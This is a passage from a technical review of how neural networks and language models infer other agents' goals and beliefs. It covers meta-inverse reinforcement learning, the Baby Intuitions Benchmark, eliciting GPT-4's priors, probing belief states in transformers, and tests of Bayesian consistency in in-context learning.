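The starting weights act as a prior because a few small steps can't take the network far from them. For simple models, the result is exactly the most probable reward function under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call this only a coarse approximation. In both cases the method produces a single reward function and doesn't assign probabilities to the alternatives.

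They tested it in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach an object or location, or carry an object somewhere. They trained the network on 1,004 tasks and then gave it five demonstrations of each new one. An agent planning with the inferred rewards succeeded on 77.3 per cent of new tasks in familiar houses and 82.6 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Without the meta-learned starting point, the figures were 65.4 and 76.5 per cent. Starting from weights trained to do well on all the tasks at once gave 60.8 and 73.3 per cent, so the gain came from training specifically for quick adjustment.

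This method changes the network's weights, so it is not in-context learning. In a simpler navigation game, Xu and colleagues also tried two networks that took the demonstrations as input and kept their weights fixed. Both overfitted, inferring rewards that worked well in the scene of the demonstration but poorly when the same objects were rearranged.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that does keep the weights fixed. One network takes a demonstration and outputs a context variable m, a set of numbers that identifies the task, such as the position of the goal. A second network takes m and outputs the reward for each action in each situation. Across the training tasks, the networks learn how rewards vary and how behaviour reveals them. Given a single demonstration of a new task, the first network infers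 only m, which is enough to determine the rewards if the task resembles those in training.

The training demonstrations are not labelled by task, so the reward network could ignore m and learn one compromise reward for all tasks. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues also train the system so that m can be recovered from the behaviour that the reward for m produces. To sample m during training, the method picks a demonstration at random and infers m from it. This means nobody has to specify a prior over tasks, and tasks that are common in the data are common in the prior.

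### Memorising agents or generalising from them

Any training set contains a finite number of agents, and a network can learn either of two quite different priors from it. Suppose the training data include only two walkers, one who goes to the library on 90 per cent of days and one who goes on 10 per cent. A new walker has gone on 12 days out of 20. A memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the two training walkers, assigns odds of 9⁴, or 6,561, to one that this is the frequent visitor, and forecasts a visit the next day with probability 0.90. A generalising predictor, whose prior is uniform over all possible frequencies, forecasts 0.59.

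In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, where each task is a different linear function. With few different tasks in training, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. Above a certain number, they behaved like the generalising predictor and could handle new functions. Raventós and colleagues called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian because the memorising predictor is optimal for the functions in the training data.

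*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. Each urn has its own mixture of ball types, so it is statistically the same as one of ToMnet's goalless agents, with balls in place of actions. The paper points out that the generalising predictor is also Bayesian, but its prior covers the wider distribution from which the training tasks came.

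They then treated training itself as a process of weighing up the two strategies. If M is the memorising predictor's forecast and G the generalising predictor's, the transformer's forecast should be

forecast = σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G

Here η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising, and σ converts it to a probability. With the constants renamed to avoid a clash with β, the formula for η is

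η = c × N^(1−a) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the smallest compressed size. A predictor that stores a thousand urns takes much more space than one that only counts balls. The evidence for memorising therefore builds up during training, but it must exceed a complexity penalty that grows with the number of tasks.

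The constants a, b and c are the only free parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to transformers' forecasts at many points during 11 training runs, then repeated this for networks and tasks of different sizes. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' forecasts for regression and agreed with 92 per cent of their classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also accounts for transformers that generalise early in training and later switch to memorising. The time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Wider networks memorise more readily, which the fitted formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

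If the same holds for agents, a network trained for a long time on a few kinds of people will tend to confidently treat an unfamiliar person as one of those kinds. Training on more kinds of people should help, while a larger network could make the problem worse. But none of the three settings involved agents with goals, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks, not from new ones. Even a generalising prior that covers every possible mix of café and library visits gives no probability to a walker going to the station.

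### Tests from infant research

ToMnet's test agents mostly came from the same populations as its training agents. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) made a harder test, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, based on experiments with infants. A network watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, then two versions of a final video. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the version that should be surprising. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

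In the test of preferences, the shape goes to the same object eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the two objects on the grid switch positions. An observer who has inferred a preference for the object should expect the shape to follow it to its new position. Other tests check whether the observer expects agents to take efficient routes, a new agent to share the first agent's preference, or an agent to fetch a key when nothing is locked. The 28,000 training episodes cover the necessary skills separately. For example, some episodes show an agent navigating to a single object, and others show an agent choosing consistently between two objects right beside it, but none show an agent navigating to the preferred one of two distant objects.

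Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Hein and Diepold later trained a transformer on the same videos (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, 2023). The last column of the table gives the results of a Bayesian model with a hand-written prior, from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

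| What the observer should expect | Three earlier networks (%) | Video transformer (%) | Hierarchical Bayesian model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3–48.3 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have different preferences | 48.2–50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| An agent settles for another object if its favourite is blocked | 74.0–81.6 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| An efficient agent takes an efficient route | 95.3–99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
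| An agent that was inefficient before may be so again | 50.1–73.8 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| An agent fetches the key only when it needs to | 67.0–79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

The three earlier networks learned that agents take short routes but not that agents have preferences. Two of them usually predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. The third learned the preferred place instead of the preferred object, so it scored well below chance on the first test. All three had done well on the training tasks, so their failure was in combining what they had learned.

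The video transformer did much better on preferences, but its high score on the last test is misleading. In 47 per cent of cases it at least partly predicted that the agent would reach the key's position in its first step, even when the key was far away. In training, the key had always been right next to the agent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build the structure of the problem into the prior. Each agent has hidden preferences, which give the probability that it will choose each object as its goal, and a hidden efficiency, which is the β of the Boltzmann-rational agent. Both carry over from one video to the next, so the model learns about the agent as well as its current goal. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two objects and all strengths of preference are equally likely at first. After it chooses the same object eight times, the probability that it will choose that object again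 is 0.9. For a new agent, the model starts again from the prior. The model counts a video as surprising if it causes a large change in the inferred goal or efficiency, or if the model cannot explain the movements well.

The near-perfect scores show that eight videos contain enough evidence for an observer with a suitable prior. But the scores are not a fair comparison of learning methods, because the Bayesian model received the positions of objects and agents directly, while the networks had to work from pixels or learn from examples what the Bayesian model's designers had built into it. Writing such a model for a less artificial world would be much harder.

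The benchmark's answers also don't always match what infants expect. Hein and Diepold cite experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, who showed infants some of the same videos. The infants expected even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting, so the transformer's 29.5 per cent on that test is closer to their behaviour than the Bayesian model's 96.6. The infants were also indifferent between the two outcomes in the tests with a blocked object and a key.

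### Learning beliefs and desires separately

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned network with some of the structure of a Bayesian model. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Every place is open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe certain places are closed. The network uses ten of a pedestrian's past walks to estimate what they like, and compares these with five recent walks to estimate which places they believe are closed. For example, if someone has stopped visiting a favourite café, they may think it has shut. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current walk so far.

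The network trained on 15 pedestrians, with their true preferences and beliefs as labels. Halfway through a walk, its top guess was right 36.3 per cent of the time for familiar pedestrians and 36.1 per cent for new ones, so it had not merely memorised the 15. Bayesian inverse planning, which was given a model of how the pedestrians choose their routes, scored 34.8 per cent for familiar pedestrians and 40.4 per cent for new ones. For familiar pedestrians, the network therefore did better than inverse planning in the middle of the walk, when the prior matters most. It did much worse once the whole route was visible, identifying their destination 55.6 per cent of the time against 93.1 per cent for inverse planning. Doering and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the network averaging over all the steps of a walk, which reduces the weight of the last one.

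The separate estimates helped most with unfamiliar beliefs. When new pedestrians also held combinations of false beliefs absent from training, the network scored 38.0 per cent at the halfway point, compared with 28.8 per cent for a network that had the same labels but could bypass the estimates when predicting the destination.

Even so, the network was poor at detecting false beliefs. It scored 33.3 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent means finding every place a pedestrian believes to be closed, with no false alarms. Removing the belief estimate changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than a percentage point in the standard tests, so most of its accuracy came from preferences and the current walk. Changing the estimates did affect its predictions. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of another activity made the network predict places suited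 to that activity more often, and marking the destination as closed made the network less likely to predict it.

### Eliciting a language model's prior

Experimenters chose the populations that all these networks trained on, but nobody chose the population of people described in a language model's training data, so the model's prior has to be inferred from its answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

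To find GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, Zhu and Griffiths told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each. The starting ages soon stopped affecting the answers, and Zhu and Griffiths treated the answers from the last round as samples from GPT-4's prior.

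This works because of a property of Bayes' rule. Suppose that the lifespans in one round follow the prior, P(h). Drawing an age d from P(d | h) for each lifespan gives pairs that follow the model's joint distribution, P(d, h). If the model then answers with a random draw from its posterior, P(h | d), the new lifespans also follow the prior. Chains that start from other distributions converge to the prior under fairly general conditions. The argument requires random draws from the posterior. If the model always gave its single best guess, the chain could settle on something else.

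For most of the everyday quantities Zhu and Griffiths tested, including film lengths and baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those that earlier researchers had elicited from people in the same way. Zhu and Griffiths compared graphs because they did not have the original human data. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate, probably because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

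They also checked whether an elicited prior predicts the model's other answers. In a task about whether a protein switches on a gene, a Bayesian model with GPT-4's elicited prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's separate judgments. A prior that treated all strengths of effect as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.85. The elicited prior had a larger advantage for proteins that switch a gene off (0.79 against 0.72), although the average error there was slightly larger. So the evidence that GPT-4 uses the elicited prior is fairly weak. As another check, *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes estimating a model's prior and posterior from its in-context predictions and comparing them with the prior it gives when asked.

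The method used for lifespans and reigns could in principle also reveal a model's prior over goals. An experimenter would show the model one step by the walker, ask where the walker is going, simulate a new step by a walker going there, and repeat. But the simulated walkers would have to step toward their destination as often as the model predicts. Suppose the model's prior probability for the library is 0.2 and it predicts that walkers step toward their destination 88 per cent of the time. If the simulated walkers do so only 62 per cent of the time, the chain will settle at 0.31 for the library instead of 0.2.

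## How beliefs are held and updated inside a transformer

A language model's answers reveal its prior only indirectly. If a network computes a posterior, researchers should be able to find it in the activations and watch it change with each observation. Several groups have looked for one in language models and in small transformers trained on processes the researchers designed.

### The residual stream, attention and probes

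A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, 64 in some of the small networks described below and thousands in a large language model. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. The running total is called the residual stream, and it holds what the network has computed so far at that token.

Each transformer layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward network transforms the numbers at each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a transformer has to use it to combine evidence from different observations.

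Researchers often read the residual stream with a linear probe:

estimated belief = W × activations + c

Researchers choose a probe's weights W and constant c so that its estimates match known answers on some inputs, then test it on others.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on hidden Markov models and probed for the posterior over the hidden state. Their example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Suppose a walker goes to the café on the first day, the library on the second, and whichever of the two a coin toss picks on the third, then starts again. An observer knows this routine but not which day of it the walker has reached.

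After each visit x, the observer updates the probability of each day j of the routine coming next:

new belief in j ∝ Σ (old belief in i) × P(x, then j | i)

The sum is over the three kinds of day, i, that today could be. At first, all three are equally likely. If the walker goes to the library, today cannot be a café day. The walker always goes to the library on a library day and goes there half the time on a coin day, so today is a library day with probability 2/3 and a coin day with probability 1/3. Tomorrow is therefore a coin day with probability 2/3 and a café day with probability 1/3.

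| Visits seen | Next is a café day | Next is a library day | Next is a coin day | Forecast: library next | Forecast: library the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Library | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Library, café | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Café, library | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Three of these beliefs give the same forecast for the next visit but different forecasts for the visit after that. A network that kept only its forecast for the next visit would lose this distinction and predict the following visit less accurately. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for tracking the whole belief.

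A belief over three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues use the term "belief-state geometry" for the arrangement of all the points an observer can reach. This geometry is a handful of points for the walker's routine and a fractal for Mess3, a process with three hidden states that each favour a different token.

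Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe to its last layer. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The result was similar when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not just forced the activations into the expected shape.

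They also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit determined by the first two. An observer of this process can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they tracked differences in the next-token forecast (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. However, the probe could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together, not from any single layer.

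These processes have three to five hidden states. A realistic model of people would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could hold only a compressed version of the posterior over them.

### How attention constrains the update

Bayes' rule works step by step, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next observation. An attention head instead handles all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it takes from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get round this. After the attention step, the residual stream holds roughly

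π + Σ [P(state now | token s) − π]

where π is the long-run probability of each state and the sum runs over the tokens s seen so far. Each token contributes a correction, calculated as if it were the only evidence.

Adding corrections in this way does not give the right posterior. For the walker bound for either the café or the library, one step towards the library raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.88, a correction of 0.38. Adding that correction twice would give 1.26, which is impossible for a probability. Bayes' rule gives 0.98. The sum still shows how many more steps the walker has taken towards the library than towards the café, so a later calculation can convert it into the right posterior. In the trained transformers, the feed-forward network makes this conversion by stretching and compressing the pattern of sums until it closely matches the exact posteriors.

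In Mess3, older tokens are weaker evidence about the current hidden state, because the state may have changed since. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction from a token n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. When x is 0.15, this factor is 0.55 one token back, 0.30 two back and 0.17 three back. The trained network's attention weights fell at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens were in the input.

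The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is above 1/3, the process changes state so often that having been in a state one step ago is evidence against being in it now, while having been there two steps ago is evidence for it. The corrections must then alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce because its attention weights cannot be negative. In these cases, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads, one for each sign, matched the theory.

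This success makes the account more convincing than one fitted after the fact. The match was closest when the tokens were only moderately informative about the hidden state. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why the network represented the first two tokens with the opposite sign from their prediction.

### Small models checked against exact posteriors

Mess3 is a single process, so a network can learn its probabilities during training. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra gave transformers a new problem in every sequence, which made memorising the answers impractical. In one task, each of 20 symbols has a different partner, which allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the network receives the pairs one by one. After k pairs, a Bayesian observer considers the remaining 20 − k partners equally likely for a new symbol. The other main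 task uses a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols for each sequence.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra mostly compared the entropy of the network's forecast with that of the exact Bayesian forecast. On the pairing task, a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average. On the hidden Markov models, a nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters was off by 0.000075 bits. A forecast can have the right entropy and still give the most probability to the wrong symbol, so they also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which was similarly small.

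The size of the error depends on the details of training. In a comparison of network designs, a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, some 650 times larger than the earlier transformer's. A network without attention (0.40) and an LSTM (0.41) did much worse, while Mamba, a newer design that carries a memory from step to step, did better than the transformer (0.024).

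The transformer trained only on sequences of 20 observations. Its error was larger on sequences of 50 but still small, at 0.029 bits, which suggests that it had learned an update it could keep repeating. A version trained without attention in its top two layers did almost as well on 20 observations, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error rose to 1.79 bits on 50. That is a large error, since even a uniform forecast over five symbols has an entropy of only 2.32 bits. A network can therefore match the Bayesian posterior closely at the lengths it trained on without having learned a general way to update it.

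In the hidden Markov task, the prompt begins with the probabilities that define the process. This is like telling someone who is watching walkers exactly how each kind of walker behaves. The experiment therefore tests whether the network can apply a likelihood it is given, and does not test the harder task of learning one.

### Evidence and steering in language models

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, but researchers can test whether a language model's beliefs change as Bayes' rule predicts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say. The prompt began with up to 128 such questions, with answers typical of a certain persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The more examples the model sees, the more likely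 it should be to answer as that persona.

They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream as the model runs. To find the vector, they averaged the model's activations over examples with the persona's answers and subtracted the average over examples with the opposite answers. Their formula combines the two influences:

log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

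N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log-odds before any examples or steering, a measures how strongly steering counts, and γ measures how strongly examples count. The constant α makes each new example count for less than the last. In Bayesian terms, the examples are evidence and steering changes the prior.

Because the two influences add up in log-odds, a small change in either can cause a sudden shift in behaviour. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log-odds reach zero, at

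N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, with made-up values, that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona's answer has a probability of 0.12 after 16 examples, 0.50 after 36 and 0.88 after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 0.50 from 36 to 16, and adding 4 reduces it to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average answers and tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. For two models of similar size from other developers, the correlations for crossover points were 0.91 and 0.97. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula still predicted its answers well.

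The fit supports the idea that examples and steering act on the same internal quantity. It is weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and an extra piece of evidence would have exactly the same effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and it fails under very strong steering, when the answers drift towards 50 per cent however many examples the prompt contains.

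### What another character believes

In these experiments, the model takes on the persona itself. To understand another agent, it also has to distinguish that agent's beliefs from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looks for this distinction in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

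Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes on individual attention heads. Probes on many heads in Mistral could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy.

They then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about Noor's belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when she saw the swap and when she missed it, and the percentage of stories for which the model got both versions right.

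| Direction of the push | Mistral: saw / missed / both | DeepSeek: saw / missed / both |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Towards "Noor believes it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Towards "Noor believes it and it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

Pushing Mistral towards a false belief doubled its accuracy when Noor missed the swap, and Mistral also got both versions right much more often. DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. It got both versions right no more often than with a random push, so it may simply have become more likely to give answers that contradict the facts.

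In a harder task, closer to inverse planning, the models had to infer the character's belief from what the character did next. The same kind of intervention raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 22 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 91 to 61 per cent.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model finds a character's belief. In their stories, Bob fills one container with a drink and Carla fills another. They studied 80 cases that Llama-3-70B answered correctly and proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, then stores the character and container labels alongside the drink. When a question names Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink,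 then uses that label to fetch the drink. The paper calls each of these two steps a lookback.

The experimenters tested this by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose Bob's beer comes first in the original story and Carla's coffee second, while in the other story Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The question in both is about Carla's drink. When the experimenters copied the activations at the final token from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from coffee to tea. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it changed to beer, which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activations held the label "first drink" but not yet the drink itself, so the model retrieved the first drink in the original story.

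If one character can watch the other, the model must add what the watcher learns. Copying the activations for a sentence about who can see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. By layer 31, the information had moved to the question. This is detailed causal evidence that the model tracks who knows what. But the stories state outright who can see whom, and the mechanism retrieves a stored fact without having to weigh probabilities, as an observer would if unsure whether Carla had looked up.

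A later paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), also attributes the difference between belief and reality to how the model routes information.

These representations can be fragile. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed models of different sizes for beliefs. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, 2024), reported that larger models represented other people's beliefs better, and that fine-tuning helped even more. But changes to the prompt affected how well the probes worked, even changes that should have helped the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, representations of the facts stayed fairly stable while those of other people's beliefs shifted with the wording. Noor's beliefs do not depend on how someone phrases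 a question about them, so a model that inferred them soundly should not show this pattern.

### From a readable belief to a used one

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes the risk that a probe can learn its task even from random activations. The shuffled beliefs in Shai and colleagues' experiment guard against this, but such controls cannot show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes models from which probes could partly read the state of the world described in a text, although the models' predictions suggested that they either had not captured that state or were not using it.

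The experiments on Noor show a similar gap. Probes could detect whether Noor believed a statement, but shifting Mistral's activations along the probe's direction alone slightly lowered its accuracy when she had missed the swap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger representation of the facts outweighed the change. The direction that worked combined Noor's belief with the facts, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which direction would help.

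A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe may also fail because it is applied too early. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the whole situation at the final token, and the model seemed to gather the relevant part only after the question. This fits the lookback mechanism, in which the model stores the information needed for an answer and combines it only when required. So a language model reading about a walker need not keep a running posterior over destinations, unlike the small transformers, which keep one over their hidden states.

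Neither Shai and colleagues nor Piotrowski and colleagues changed any activations, so their results show that the network encodes beliefs, but not that it uses them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not directly test" whether the network uses its beliefs for Bayesian updating. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra removed layers and attention heads, which made the forecasts much worse. This shows that the network needs those parts, but removing a part can make forecasts worse whether or not that part holds a belief.

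Bigelow and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Prakash and colleagues all changed activations directly. Adding a vector can shift answers for reasons unrelated to belief, as DeepSeek's results suggest. Copying activations between stories is a stricter test because the theory predicts a specific new answer, and general damage to the network would be unlikely to consistently change the answer from coffee to beer.

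The same method could test whether a network uses how confident it is about a goal. If it does, copying the encoded posterior from a record with two steps towards the library into a record with only one should raise the predicted probability of another step towards the library from 0.79 to 0.87. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest to this test when they intervened on flight preferences, but they only replaced one preference with another.

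## Whether language models update their beliefs consistently

A Bayesian observer's forecasts have certain properties whatever its prior, so researchers can test a language model's forecasts for these properties without knowing what the model ought to believe.

### Order, drift and bets

Suppose a walker goes to either the café or the library each day, and an observer considers all frequencies equally likely at first. After L library visits in n days, the observer's forecast for another is

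P(library next) = (L + 1) / (n + 2)

After two visits to the library and one to the café, the observer gives a probability of 3/5 that the next visit will be to the library, whatever order the visits came in. The observer treats the visits as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same visits is equally probable. Conversely, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that any predictor that treats sequences of every length as exchangeable must forecast like a Bayesian observer with some prior, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

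To test for this, an experimenter shuffles the evidence and checks whether the forecast changes. It changes if the predictor gives more weight to recent visits. Suppose a predictor starts with a count of one for each of two places and halves both counts before recording each visit. Its forecast is the library's share of the total.

| Order of visits | Bayesian forecast for the library | Forecast with halved counts |
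|---|---|---|
| Café, library, library | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Library, café, library | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Library, library, café | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The second property, called the martingale property, is that on exchangeable data, today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the observer might make tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the observer gives a library visit a probability of 0.60, and would raise this to 4/6 after another library visit or lower it to 3/6 after a café visit. The average is 0.60 × 4/6 + 0.40 × 3/6 = 0.60, which matches today's forecast. If a library visit would instead raise the forecast to 0.80, the average would be 0.68, and the observer would already expect, before seeing any new evidence, to become more confident.

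A predictor can have the martingale property and still depend on the order of the data. After the last sequence in the table, the halving predictor's forecast of 0.44 will become either 0.72 or 0.22, and the average of these, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, is 0.44. The martingale property is therefore necessary for Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, but not sufficient.

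The third test treats probabilities as prices. An observer who gives the library a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the walker goes there. If they give the café 0.5, they should be willing to pay 50p for a similar café ticket. The two tickets together cost £1.10 and will pay exactly £1, so the observer is certain to lose 10p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

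An observer who forecasts 0.50 whatever the walker does passes all three tests, so most studies also compare a model's forecasts with a Bayesian reference.

### Early tests with coins

Falck and colleagues illustrate the martingale property with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the remaining results. The generated results add no new information, so on average they should not change the model's forecast for a real patient.

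Their main experiment used coin flips instead of patients. They showed 50 flips to models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B, and had the models repeatedly generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most drifted no more than a Bayesian reference would by chance, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

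Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They acknowledged that small lapses add up over long sequences. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each flip will lapse at least once in 22 per cent of runs of 25 flips, and in 63 per cent of runs of 100. The failures on shorter sequences are therefore stronger evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) later had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the prompt, and also found that the models' probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

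Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, which studied how models respond to flips they are shown. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Seeing actual flips helped much more. Three flips clearly improved the forecasts, although even 100 did not fully correct them.

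They then changed the coin's chance of heads from 75 per cent for 50 flips to 25 per cent for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes a fixed coin, did not match the models' forecasts well. A version that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip fitted much better, almost perfectly in some cases. The halving predictor above has a γ of 0.5. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-8B at 0.88.

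The discount that Gupta and colleagues call slight has a large effect. However many flips a model is shown, their total weight cannot exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) fresh ones, which is about eleven flips for the Mistral model, eight for Llama and only one and a half for Gemma. The model's estimate of a coin's bias therefore always stays uncertain. But the coin did change, and a Bayesian observer who expected changes would also discount old evidence. Discounting would help with a walker who often changes destination but hurt with one whose tastes are stable.

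In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins whose bias stayed the same for 100 flips. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.50. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts were frequently too close to 0 or 1. Some of this overconfidence may come from asking the models to predict the next flip. A model trained to give the most likely answer could put nearly all its probability on heads even if it had correctly estimated that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The smaller models' forecasts also depended on whether the flips came in one message or one at a time, which would make no difference to a Bayesian observer.

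### The cost of order effects

A violation shows that a model is not exactly Bayesian, but it may hardly affect the model's predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure its cost in log loss. They compare the model with a Bayesian predictor on the same evidence in different orders and split the average extra loss into two parts:

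average KL(Bayes ‖ one order) = KL(Bayes ‖ average over orders) + cost of using one order

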